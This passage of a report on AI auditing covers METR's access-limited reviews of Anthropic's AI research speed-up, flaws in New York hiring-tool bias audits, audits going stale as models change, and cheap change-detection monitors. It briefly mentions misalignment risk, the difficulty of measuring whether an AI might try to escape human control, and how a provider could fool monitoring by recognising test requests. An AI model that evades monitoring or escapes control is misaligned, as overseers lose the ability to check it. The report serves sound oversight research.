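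| AAL-4 | Evidence strong enough to rule out significant deception by the company | Conclusions that do not depend on the company's honesty | Not yet feasible |

A level describes confidence in the auditor's conclusions, whatever they are. An AAL-2 audit could find that a company's safeguards are poor, and that finding would deserve more trust than a favourable one at AAL-1.

The levels should also make it easier to spot what Brundage and colleagues call abstraction errors, in which an auditor examines one part and draws a conclusion about the whole. Tests of a chatbot, for instance, do not establish whether its developer protects the model from theft. The levels will help only if auditors apply them honestly to their own work. Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations, including METR, that assess AI companies and would gain work if the proposal spread.

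### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Three reviews that METR published in the autumn of 2026 show how much access can vary even when the auditor and the company stay the same. The first, METR (2026), assessed the research abilities of a new model, Claude Mythos 5.1, before its release. The second was *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The third and deepest, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026), examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own AI research.

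| Review | What METR examined | Anthropic's control over the text |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1, September | Mainly the company's scores on 212 benchmarks, its answers to a questionnaire and one interview, plus a few tests during ten working days of access to the model | Could review and edit it; METR approved the final version |
| Misalignment section, October | The company's internal risk report | Could veto or redact it; redacted nothing |
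| Research speed-up, November | Extensive internal data and interviews | Could redact non-public information; redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative |

For the November assessment, METR spent 11 weeks examining records of training compute, staffing, employee surveys and the performance of released and unreleased models, and interviewed roughly 15 employees (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's own list of what it saw, which also includes Anthropic's analyses of the speed-up and forecasts for a future model. Anthropic could still refuse individual requests.

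Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models. For the newest systems, it therefore lacked even black-box access, which Cen and Alur regard as the minimum. This hindered METR less than one might expect, because it was assessing a company's rate of progress, which nobody can measure by querying one model.

Most of the METR staff involved concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Part of the evidence was a composite of many benchmark scores, which had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The confidence interval for that figure, 1.5 to 2.8, covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The estimate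 ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 when METR changed its assumption about how task difficulty was distributed. Adding models from other companies lowered the estimate to 1.4, according to Lorica.

Mowshowitz writes that with public models alone, one could argue that Anthropic had made a single jump with its Mythos model and otherwise kept to its old pace. The scores of newer, unreleased models made a lasting change in pace look more likely. METR also knew when each model had become available to most employees, so it could place the unreleased models on the same timeline as the others.

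The interviews and staff polls were harder to interpret. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but now tried far more. Another thought hiring was probably the main cause of the speed-up. In informal polls, employees estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. Brinsa reports that METR treated this as very loose evidence. A researcher who writes code 12 times faster may still have to wait for a training run to finish.

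Eleven weeks of access to internal data gave METR good evidence that progress had accelerated, but a much less certain explanation of why. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration. It attributed about 80% of the speed-up in October 2026 to AI, but this was a subjective estimate, and Anthropic's own staff did not agree on the figure.

The public can check only part of this. METR had negotiated the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended on the missing material. It used that right to report that Anthropic had removed a majority of the most informative evidence. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR listed the important evidence that it could and could not discuss, although it found some redactions hard to describe without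 revealing the confidential information. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic also removed METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks that might slow further acceleration. Readers learned that METR had found no clear bottleneck, but could not see how it had looked for one.

Brinsa quotes METR's acknowledgement that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Another expert might have judged differently, because much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster. His argument has some merit, since publishing ways to speed up AI research could increase the risk that METR was assessing. But secrecy also protects Anthropic's business, and an outsider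 cannot tell which motive lies behind a particular redaction. A regulator with the full report could judge that. Mowshowitz wants the US Congress to obtain it, by subpoena if necessary.

Before the assessment appeared, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, raised a broader objection in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), arguing that nobody can develop safety standards from expert judgement that others cannot inspect. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control, and companies do not make standardised claims that an auditor could verify or refute. Investors accept a financial auditor's opinion on confidential accounts partly because the accounting rules are public. METR had no comparable rules for deciding how far AI had sped up research, so readers of its assessment had to trust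 its method as well as its reading of the evidence.

Private access let METR compare what Anthropic had told the public with what it had written internally. According to Brinsa, the public version of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report said that AI had greatly sped up the company's research, but by less than a factor of two. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered a figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

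In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published alongside the main assessment, the evaluators agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models the company had on 15 July was low. But they thought it plausible that those models had already crossed its early warning threshold.

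## How New York's hiring audits measure bias

Auditors of hiring software in New York City follow a set formula, unlike METR at Anthropic. Local Law 144 of 2021 bars employers and employment agencies from using an "automated employment decision tool" unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify applicants who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) has enforced the law since July 2023.

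A fixed formula makes the audits easier to compare, and anyone with the counts can check the arithmetic. Most of the audits' weaknesses come from the data put into the formula and the cut-off it assumes.

### What the auditor has to calculate

The detailed rules, in DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), cover tools that score, rank, classify or recommend candidates if the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including human ones. The rules apply to screening even if a person makes the final choice. According to DCWP's FAQ, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), the law does not cover programs that search a résumé bank or invite people to apply, because those people have not yet applied for a specific job.

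If the tool decides who moves forward, the auditor calculates two quantities for each group:

selection rate = number selected / number who applied

impact ratio = the group's selection rate / the selection rate of the most selected group

If the tool gives scores instead, the auditor finds the sample's median score and replaces the selection rate with the scoring rate, the share of a group that scored above that median. The auditor repeats the calculation for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for the two combined. The table shows part of DCWP's worked example for a résumé screener.

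| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 797 | 412 | 52% | 1.00 |
| Asian | 616 | 302 | 49% | 0.95 |
| Native American or Alaska Native | 41 | 18 | 44% | 0.85 |
| Black | 390 | 170 | 44% | 0.84 |

In the combined categories, the lowest ratio is 0.789, for Native American women. The tool selected 7 of the 17 women, and selecting one more would have raised the ratio to 0.90. The auditor may omit the ratio for any category that makes up less than 2% of the data, but the summary must still give that category's size and rate, and the reason for omitting the ratio.

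US federal agencies generally treat an impact ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 does not adopt this or any other pass mark, so an employer who announces that a tool "passed" its New York bias audit is using a standard that the city never set. DCWP's second worked example, a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit", has impact ratios of 0.58 for White applicants and 0.33 for Asian women. An employer with those results would still have met the audit requirement. DCWP confirms that employers need not take any specific action because of an audit's results, though other laws against discrimination still apply.

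A low ratio does not prove discrimination, because applicants from different groups may differ in their qualifications. It also does not show whether the tool is worse than the recruiters it replaces. A public commenter on the city's rulemaking page, DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)*, argued that recruiters who skim a CV for ten seconds are more biased and leave no record to audit. The required calculations cannot settle that, because they do not compare the tool with human recruiters.

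In July 2026 the same page still listed the April 2023 text as the adopted rule, and in August DCWP's page on the law, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, mentioned no amendment. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a study of how such tools affect the city's own employees but does not change the bias audits. Enforcement may become tougher. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that a state review called enforcement "ineffective", and WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) predicts more aggressive investigations. WilmerHale also urges companies to comment on proposed rules, but those rules concern junk fees and AI chatbots.

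### What 116 audits reported

In *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues analysed every Local Law 144 audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. They counted 116 audits, each covering one tool and job position, in 44 reports from 31 organisations. The audited tools came from at least 22 vendors. The search took hundreds of hours, partly because few employers publish audits. The researchers, some of whom worked for the ACLU, released their data and code. They recorded figures as published, even when a selection rate did not match the counts in the same table.

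In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. Of the individual sets of results (by sex, by race or by both combined), 23% contained a ratio that low. None of the low ratios came from a comparison by sex alone. In 41% of the sets with a low ratio, a non-White group's rate was less than four-fifths of a White group's. In the rest of these sets, there was no clear pattern to which groups did better or worse.

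The 53% figure does not mean that half the tools discriminate. An audit that uses all of DCWP's categories contains 23 ratios: two for sex, seven for race and ethnicity, and 14 for the combinations. If each ratio had an independent 4% chance of falling below 0.8, about 61% of these audits would contain at least one ratio below 0.8. The 4% assumption is realistic, since an earlier study by Lucas Wright and colleagues, which Gerchick and colleagues cite, found that 96% of 386 ratios in 13 audit reports exceeded 0.8. Small groups, such as the 17 Native American women in DCWP's example, can easily produce a low ratio by chance. Still, the 96% figure alone does not show how many audits contained a possible warning sign.

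Auditors differed even in how they applied the formula. The city's definition compares each group with the most selected group, so an impact ratio cannot exceed 1, yet 54% of the audits contained a ratio above 1. Most of these were DCI Consulting Group's audits of HireVue tools. DCI combined the data in a way that sometimes made a less selected group the basis for comparison. Another audit appeared to use the most selected group among those that made up more than 2% of the data.

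The choice of comparison group can hide a disparity. Suppose a tool selects 60% of a very small group, 50% of a second group and 40% of a third. Compared with the small group, the third has a ratio of 0.67. If the auditor leaves the small group out, the third group's ratio rises to 0.8, even though the tool's selections haven't changed.

Applicants would not want to be selected by two tools from the company HackerRank, one of which detects plagiarism, so a high selection rate is bad for a group. Gerchick and colleagues excluded both tools from their analysis of the ratios, but a reader skimming one of the audit reports for these tools could mistake the disadvantaged group for the favoured one.

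### Other employers' data, random scores and repeated results

The rules normally require historical data, meaning records of how the tool assessed real candidates. Of the 44 reports, 75% used historical data and 16% used test data, which means any other data. Gerchick and colleagues could not identify the type of data in the remaining 9%.

An audit may pool historical data from many employers. An employer may rely on a pooled audit if it gave the auditor its own data or has never used the tool. The rules set no minimum share for the employer's own records, and DCWP does not require the pooled employers to have hired for the same type of job. Yet employers often use the same tool differently, such as by setting different cut-off scores.

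In a hypothetical case, ten employers each use the same tool to assess 1,000 men and 1,000 women. Nine select half of each group. The tenth selects half of the men but only 20% of the women. Across all ten employers, the tool has selected 47% of women and 50% of men, an impact ratio of 0.94. The tenth employer can post that figure on its website, although its own ratio is 0.4.

Pooling can also make a fair employer look bad. Suppose one employer has 900 male and 100 female applicants and selects 60% of each group, while another has 100 male and 900 female applicants and selects 20% of each. Each employer has a ratio of 1.0, but the pooled selection rates are 56% for men and 24% for women, which gives a ratio of 0.43. Readers cannot tell whether either problem exists unless the auditor reports results by employer. Gerchick and colleagues often could not tell how much of an employer's own data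 an audit contained.

Pooling may also explain why identical results, which the researchers called "silent duplicates", appeared under different employers' names. Audits of HireVue tools posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington seemed to include results from the same analyses. DCI carried out every audit in which the researchers found duplicates, and all but one of those audits described HireVue tools. The researchers could not establish the cause in every case, and the rules permit employers to share an audit. But a job applicant who read all four reports might reasonably count them as four separate pieces of evidence about the software, even though some of the figures probably came from one calculation.

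An auditor may use test data if there is too little historical data for a "statistically significant" audit, but DCWP has not defined that term or set requirements for test data. The agency says it wants to allow flexibility while best practices develop, but it requires the published summary to explain why the auditor used test data and where the data came from.

In some audits, the applicants' scores came from a standard random-number function in the programming language Python. When scores are random, about half of each group will score above the median, so the impact ratios will be close to 1, apart from chance variation. The result would be the same for a fair tool, a biased tool or no tool at all. Other test data produced exactly equal selection rates for every group. Disclosing that data were "randomly generated" helps only if the reader understands what that implies.

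### Applicants of unknown race or sex

An auditor can calculate a group's rate only from applicants whose group is known. The rules require the summary to give the number of people left out because their group is unknown. In 83% of the audits, some applicants' race or sex was unknown, and in several, these applicants far outnumbered the rest.

Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much the missing people could matter. Let *applied* and *selected* be the numbers of known members of a group who applied and whom the tool selected, and let *x* be the number of applicants of unknown group. If *k* of those *x* people belong to the group, and the tool selected *j* of the *k*, the group's true selection rate is:

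(selected + *j*) / (applied + *k*)

Each additional rejected member lowers the rate, and each additional selected member raises it or leaves it at 100%. The rate is therefore lowest if all *x* people belong to the group and the tool rejected every one of them. It is highest if they all belong to the group and the tool selected them all. So:

selected / (applied + *x*) ≤ rate ≤ (selected + *x*) / (applied + *x*)

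The researchers turned these into bounds on the impact ratio by dividing both ends by the most selected group's rate, which they held fixed.

Suppose a tool selected 50 of the 100 applicants known to belong to one group, and the top group's rate was also 0.5. The first group's published ratio is 1.0. If another 50 applicants are of unknown group and all of them belong to the first group, its true rate could be anywhere from 50/150, if none of them was selected, to 100/150, if all were. Its ratio could therefore be anywhere from 0.67 to 1.33. At the upper end, the first group would be the most selected, and the other group's ratio would be 0.75. So either group could fall short of the four-fifths rule even though the published ratio is 1.0.

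The same calculation works on DCWP's résumé example, in which the tool also assessed 250 people whose sex or race was unknown. The published ratio for Black applicants is 0.84, but if race was missing for all 250, the true ratio could be anywhere from 0.51 to 1.27.

Among the ratios for which the researchers could calculate bounds, 70% could have been below 0.8. This figure is based on the extreme assumption that every unknown applicant belonged to one group and that the tool rejected them all, which cannot be true of several groups at once. Under the milder assumption that the unknown applicants have the same mix of groups as the known ones, the figure falls to 28%. For instance, if the group in the earlier example made up a fifth of the known applicants, only 10 of the 50 unknown applicants would belong to it, and its ratio would lie between 0.91 and 1.09.

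Neither percentage estimates how many tools violate the rule, and both include ratios that were already below 0.8. Based on earlier work, the researchers thought the milder assumption was unlikely to hold in practice. People who decline to state their race may well differ from those who do. For many audits, then, the published data don't show whether the ratio is above or below 0.8.

Gerchick and colleagues recommend that auditors also publish the selection rate among applicants of unknown group, which would narrow the range considerably. Suppose the tool selected 25 of the 50 unknown applicants in the first example. At worst, the 25 rejected applicants all belong to the group and the 25 selected do not, so the group's selection rate is 50/125. At best, the reverse is true and the rate is 75/125. The ratio must then lie between 0.8 and 1.2.

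### Why the median can hide bias

The scoring rate depends on how many people in each group score above the median. But employers rarely advance exactly half of their applicants, and two groups with the same share of people above the median can have very different shares near the top. Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply, and the employer interviews the 20 with the highest scores.

| | Group A | Group B | Impact ratio |
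|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 | |
| Above the median score | 50 | 50 | 1.0 |
| Among the top 20 | 18 | 2 | 0.11 |

The audit would report a ratio of 1.0, although members of group A are nine times as likely to get an interview.

Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) described this problem in *Local Law 144* before DCWP adopted the final rule. They work for Holistic AI, an audit firm that produced about a fifth of the reports Gerchick and colleagues later collected. DCWP's first draft had compared groups' average scores. The agency replaced that with the comparison at the median, which Filippi and colleagues considered better but still inadequate.

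In one example, two groups' scores follow bell curves centred on 50, one narrow and one wide. The median-based ratio is always 1, however much their spreads differ. If the standard deviations (a measure of spread) are 5 and 15, a cut-off of 60 admits about 2% of the narrow group and 25% of the wide one, a ratio of 0.09. A cut-off of 40 admits 98% of the narrow group and 75% of the wide one, so the wide group is now at a disadvantage, with a ratio of 0.77. An employer could change which group is disadvantaged by moving the cut-off, and the audit result would stay the same.

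Filippi and colleagues also tested real scores for 77,460 candidates from a recruitment company. The company had trained ten models that scored people from 0 to 100, and it used 50 as the cut-off. For each model, they compared the ratios at the median with the ratios at 50, for both gender and ethnicity. In four of the 20 comparisons, some group's ratio was below 0.8 under one measure but not the other. In three of those four, the ratio was below 0.8 only at the company's cut-off. For one model, candidates of two or more ethnicities had a ratio of 0.85 at the median but 0.75 at the cut-off.

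This is decent evidence that the problem occurs in practice, but it does not show that it is common. The two measures gave the same result in 16 of 20 comparisons. In three of the other four, the median missed a disparity that appeared at the real cut-off, though in one of these the ratio only fell from 0.80 to 0.79, just below the threshold. In the fourth, the median showed a disparity that the real cut-off did not. But this company's cut-off lay in the middle of its scale, and the gap between the measures could be larger at an employer that interviews only the top few per cent.

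Filippi and colleagues suggest two alternatives when nobody knows the cut-off. An auditor can average the impact ratio over all possible cut-offs, or calculate the share of cut-offs at which the ratio is at least 0.8. For the same model, the ratio for Black candidates was at least 0.8 at only 33% of cut-offs. Both measures give cut-offs that no employer would use the same weight as realistic ones, unless the auditor adjusts the measures. If the auditor knows the actual cut-off, Filippi and colleagues prefer to test there, and the result is also the easiest to understand.

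Holistic AI also raised the issue in a January 2023 comment to DCWP on the draft rule, warning that scores clustered around two separate values could make the measure misleading. DCWP kept the median in the final rule three months later.

### Choosing data after seeing the results

An auditor or employer who has seen several possible results can publish the most flattering one, and every figure in the published audit may still be correct. Gerchick and colleagues call this risk "discrimination-hacking", by analogy with p-hacking, in which a researcher tries different analyses until one gives a statistically significant result.

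Suppose a tool selects 50% of men and 37.5% of women in the long run, a ratio of 0.75. In a sample of 200 men and 200 women, the ratio would be 0.8 or more about 30% of the time by chance. If the employer has five such samples, say one from each of five quarters, the chance that at least one reaches 0.8 is more than 80%. The employer can then commission an audit of that quarter.

New York's rules allow choices that could make an audit's results look better. According to DCWP, the law doesn't specify which historical data an audit must use. An employer may limit the data to one region or period, and the audit should explain why. The choice between an employer's own data and pooled data could also affect the results, as could the treatment of groups that make up less than 2% of the data. An auditor could also try several cut-offs, or several ways of grouping scores, and report only the best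 result. Some of the HireVue audits instead published results at more than one cut-off, which gives readers more information.

Gerchick and colleagues do not report finding anyone who did this, and an outsider could hardly detect it, because the published summary contains only the analysis that the employer chose. In interviews for an earlier study by Lara Groves and colleagues, some auditors worried that the law's room for interpretation would let bad actors cherry-pick their data. A simple safeguard would be to fix the period, the data source and the cut-off before anyone calculates a ratio, and to publish every result from that plan.

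### What auditors cannot obtain

Auditors have a reasonable defence against some of these criticisms. The auditors Groves and colleagues interviewed had serious trouble getting the data they thought they needed. Filippi and colleagues write that auditors usually have only the model's outputs, not the model itself or the applicants' information. Auditors also lack records of who would have done the job well, so they have to compare groups' outcomes instead of their error rates, which ProPublica compared for COMPAS.

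DCWP prohibits inferred demographic data in these audits, so an auditor may not estimate an applicant's unknown race from a name or address. This prevents auditors from misclassifying individuals, but it also removes one way of checking whether applicants whose demographics are unknown fared worse than the rest. An employer that collects no demographic data can use test data instead. The law requires results only for race and sex, so an audit can be complete without mentioning age, disability or pregnancy.

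Several auditors and outside experts told the agency about such gaps while it was drafting the rules. Holistic AI warned about small samples. In a comment published in DCWP's *Public Comments Proposed Rules Related to Automated Employment Decision Tools Updated*, the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, pointed out that the law defined the impact ratio but not what would make an audit adequate. DCWP responded to some criticism. The final version added the requirement to publish the number of people of unknown race or sex, which Gerchick and colleagues needed to calculate their bounds.

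The defence is limited because the required calculations are only a minimum. DCWP says auditors may explain the data or calculations further. An auditor who has the scores can add the ratio at the employer's actual cut-off. One who has the outcomes for applicants whose race is unknown can publish bounds on the ratio without guessing it. The rules did not require auditors to accept random numbers as evidence about a hiring tool.

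## How long an audit result stays true

An audit describes a system as it was when the auditor tested it. Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion about an AI system may become misleading within days or weeks, because companies keep adjusting the model and the software around it and people start to use it differently. New York nevertheless lets an employer rely on a hiring audit for a year, and the EU requires only one audit a year for large platforms.

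An old audit can still be right about the system it tested. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026) argues that a 500-day-old study may still be authoritative about a past event, while a 20-day-old benchmark result may already mislead. A job applicant rejected by a hiring tool in 2025 could cite a 2025 audit of that tool for years. The 2021 findings on Epic's first sepsis model still mattered in 2025 to the hospitals that had kept that version. But an audit can lose its value as a description of the system in use today, and how soon it does depends on who can change the system.

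Many organisations use software that sends requests to a named language model on a provider's computers, and the provider can change what comes back in two ways. It can keep the model but serve it differently, for example with new hardware, safety filters or default settings. In July 2026 Anthropic redeployed its Fable 5 model with the same weights and a new safety filter. The provider can also replace or retire the model. On 8 October 2026 Google began routing requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash.

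### Three audits of the same investment decision

*Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) measured how such changes affect an audit. Models from five providers (OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek, Mistral and Anthropic) played a venture capitalist who read a short pitch for a language-learning app and decided whether to invest and how much. The pitch stayed the same, but the founder's gender, origin and university varied. Names and pronouns signalled gender and one of six origins, and the founder had attended either an elite university (Harvard, Oxford or Tsinghua) or a less prestigious one in the same country.

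Each model assessed 216 different founders 25 times each, which took 5,400 calls per pitch. Facchini tested four models in September 2025 and six in September 2026. Five weeks later, Facchini again tested six models, using the original pitch and five new pitches, which brought the total to 248,400 calls.

By September 2026, only one of the first four models was still available under the same name and through the same service.

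| Model audited in September 2025 | What happened to it | Notice promised | Notice given |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | Still available; OpenAI later set its shutdown for 14 January 2027 | 6 months | 3 months |
| Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash | Google shut it down on 1 June 2026 | None for stable models | About 3.5 months |
| Mistral Large 2411 | Mistral retired it on 31 May 2026 | 6 months | 3 months |
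| DeepSeek-V3.1, hosted by Together AI | Together AI withdrew it from the service Facchini had used on 14 May 2026 | 2 to 3 weeks | Unknown |

Anthropic, whose model was added to the study in 2026, promises at least 60 days' notice on its *Model deprecations* page. All of these periods are shorter than the year for which a New York audit counts.

In the two cases where Facchini could compare what a provider promised with what it did, the provider gave half the promised notice. The evidence is stronger for OpenAI than for Mistral, because Facchini read the policies in October 2026, two weeks after OpenAI's announcement but eight months after Mistral's, and Mistral's policy may have changed in between. OpenAI allows itself to give less notice for safety or compliance reasons, but it gave no reason for doing so with GPT-4.1. It gave six months' notice for GPT-5 and o3, so it does not always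 give short notice.

The retirement date can also depend on where a customer gets the model. Microsoft scheduled the same version of GPT-4.1 to be retired from its cloud service on 14 October 2026, three months before OpenAI's date. Facchini found no public contract that guaranteed a stable model or a notice period for a particular model, though large customers may negotiate better terms privately.

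### The model that kept its name

In September 2025, GPT-4.1 offered founders from elite universities on average €16,950 more than other founders. A year later the gap had fallen to €12,966. Facchini also reports the gap as Cohen's *d* (the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation), which fell from 0.47 to 0.37. An advantage for founders with French names (*d* = 0.30) disappeared. Compared with having studied in the United States, the disadvantage of having studied in China shrank by 60%, and the disadvantage of having studied in Britain shrank by 79%.

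The nine effects that Facchini measured, taken together, differed between the two years by more than chance would easily explain (p = 0.005). But no single effect passed the strictest test, which accounted for differences between individual names and for the number of comparisons. The evidence that GPT-4.1's pattern of bias changed is therefore stronger than the evidence about which part changed.

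The cause is also unclear. The wording was not responsible, because the prompts were identical to the last character. Facchini's software did not record in 2025 which model had answered, so it remains possible that OpenAI changed how it served the model or replaced it under the same name. When Facchini repeated the test five weeks after the second round, the elite premium was 0.38, almost unchanged. That suggests the earlier change was more than everyday fluctuation, although one repeat is not enough to measure how large that fluctuation is.

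Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) looked for such changes directly in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*. Every hour, they sent the single letter "x" to 189 endpoints (particular models on particular providers' services) and recorded the probabilities each model gave to the possible first tokens, or words and parts of words, of its answer. Over more than four months they found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, an average of 0.86 per endpoint per year. If changes came independently at that rate, an endpoint would have about a 58% chance of at least one within a year.

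The rate ranged from 2.2 a year at Fireworks to zero on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. The OpenAI result suggests that a model with a fixed name can stay stable for months. It is consistent with Facchini's result for GPT-4.1, because the monitoring covered only the first few months of Facchini's year and was designed to ignore small shifts.

### A lasting bias and an expired measurement

The preference for elite universities appeared in all 16 tests that used the original pitch, with *d* between 0.17 and 0.88. Across six models and six pitches, from bookkeeping software to second-hand children's clothes, it appeared in 35 of 36 combinations and was statistically clear in 33. The three combinations where it was not statistically clear all came from one model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Facchini chose this preference because it was large enough to track over time, and does not argue that it is unfair.

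The bias toward founders from elite universities changed in size and form from model to model. DeepSeek's older model funded these founders 7 percentage points more often than others, and its successor 33 points more often. Among founders who got money, however, the gap in the amount fell from €30,435 to €9,403. An auditor who compared only those amounts would have reported a large improvement, although the gap in funding rates had widened.

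Facchini explains these results with "evidence anchoring", a theory about whether a property belongs to one model or a whole class of models, and who controls changes to the model. The elite premium seems to belong to the class, probably because providers train their models on similar data, which reflect investors' past preferences. Its measured size applies only to one model on one date. When the provider changes that model, the measurement may no longer be correct even if the bias remains. The organisation using the model must answer for its decisions, but it does not control these changes and may not hear of them.

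This distinction is useful, but the study supports it for only one invented task, and most clearly for one trait. The preference for female founders also appeared in all 16 tests. The effects of origin were much less stable. Each origin group had only three names per gender, and nobody had checked the names with human readers. Facchini developed most of the theory after seeing the first two rounds of data. Only one prediction came before the data that tested it, namely that the elite premium would appear across different pitches.

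The claim about expiry has a similar weakness, because only GPT-4.1 could be compared under the same name after a year. Facchini could compare five models over five weeks. Three showed no clear change, and GPT-5.6 Sol's premium halved, but that change did not pass the strictest test. The premium for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 clearly rose, from 0.71 to 0.88. Either Anthropic changed something or the model's behaviour varies from one run to the next, in which case a single test describes it poorly even on the day it is run. The study therefore gives good reason not to assume that a result holds for a year, but it cannot show how long a result does hold.

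### Repeating the audit when the model changes

Facchini recommends that organisations repeat an audit whenever a provider announces a model's retirement or redirects its name to a different model. Brundage and colleagues want each certificate to state the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and safety settings, and to lapse or drop to a lower status when those conditions no longer hold. They still recommend reviewing slow-moving matters, such as a company's governance, once or twice a year. Similarly, an aviation organisation that changes so much that it no longer meets the requirements must apply to amend its certificate.

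The work needed to keep an audit current depends on which changes require a new one. Repeating Facchini's test on one model takes 5,400 short calls, but a full audit with interviews and document reviews takes much more work. OpenAI says in its documentation that its infrastructure settings change a few times a year, so a rule requiring a new audit after every change could mean several audits a year. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge there is no consensus yet on which changes are large enough to matter.

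Such a rule also relies on the provider to report changes. Retirements are easy to catch when the provider publishes shutdown dates that customers' software can check automatically, as OpenAI does. Changes to a model still in service are harder to catch, and sometimes even the provider doesn't know about them. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) cites infrastructure bugs at Anthropic in 2025 that affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at their peak and went undetected for weeks.

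### Recording the version and auditing the class

Facchini also wants every response to identify the model version that produced it. This would take little effort, and it would have removed some of the doubt about the 2025 results. Customers can already request a fixed version instead of a general name. Using the general name may expose them to "silent updates in model behavior", according to Mistral AI's *Model lifecycle policy*. But the provider writes the record and decides what it covers. Claude Fable 5.1 returned the same model name in September and October 2026, although its elite premium had grown. A useful record would have to cover the safety filters and serving settings as well as the model.

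An audit of a whole class of models would depend less on any one version, but it requires more calls. Facchini's test of six models on six pitches took 194,400 calls, 36 times as many as one model on one pitch. Such an audit can show that a bias is widespread and that auditors should look for it in every new model. It cannot show that a future model will be free of bias, since a provider might remove an old bias or introduce a new one. An employer also cannot use it to determine how large the bias is in the tool it uses. Even within a single model, the size of the elite premium varied with the pitch, by a factor of 1.6 for Claude and 2.7 for Mistral.

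### Continuous monitoring and control of the data

Monitoring for changes has become very cheap. At GPT-4.1's prices, the hourly test with the letter "x" costs about $0.14 a year, compared with $146 and $332 for two older methods. However, the test needs probabilities, and only 23% of the endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned them.

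Chauvin and colleagues' later method needs only the text of the answers. It searches for prompts on which two possible first tokens are almost tied, so that even a tiny change to the model can stop one of them from appearing. This costs about $2.20 a year at the same prices, and they found suitable prompts on 78% of the endpoints they searched. In 23 days of monitoring, 8 of 53 endpoints showed a lasting change. The host's public changelog confirmed one of these changes, in which the host had redirected a Mistral model's name to an entirely different model.

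These tests can detect a single step of further training, but they don't show what changed or whether it affected how anyone is treated. They work best as an alarm that prompts the auditor to repeat the fairness test. An auditor who repeats the fairness test only after an alarm saves money but could miss a change that doesn't affect the first token.

Providers can also hinder monitoring. A provider could recognise the monitoring requests and keep giving them the old answers, though customers might notice inconsistencies elsewhere. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, which blocked the one-token test there but not on OpenAI's own service. When the researchers asked four providers about suspected changes, two did not reply and two declined to give details.

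No single party has all the data needed for monitoring. The provider has records of its changes to the tool, the employer knows which applicants the tool rejected, and an outside auditor may have only the tool's answers to test questions. An employer that monitors its own tool can withhold an unfavourable result, much as it can choose a quarter with favourable results for a New York audit. An auditor or regulator who receives the data directly would be harder to mislead. The employer's records matter even if the provider never changes the model, because a different mix of applicants can change the impact ratio, and testing the model alone would not detect that.

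## Who chooses and pays the auditor

Even an auditor with complete records and the current version of a system may have a reason to keep quiet about a defect. In most commissioned audits, the auditee selects the auditor, pays the fee and decides whether to hire the same firm again. Large platforms do this under the Digital Services Act, as listed companies do for their financial accounts. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested a different arrangement in India. At the time, they knew of no enacted reform that had fundamentally changed auditors' incentives.

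### How a client can influence its auditor

An auditor who hopes for another contract has a reason to please the client, even without a bribe, and may do so unconsciously. Duflo and colleagues cite psychological research suggesting that auditors cannot stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. They also cite a comparison of two credit rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. Their ratings of the same companies differed more when the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

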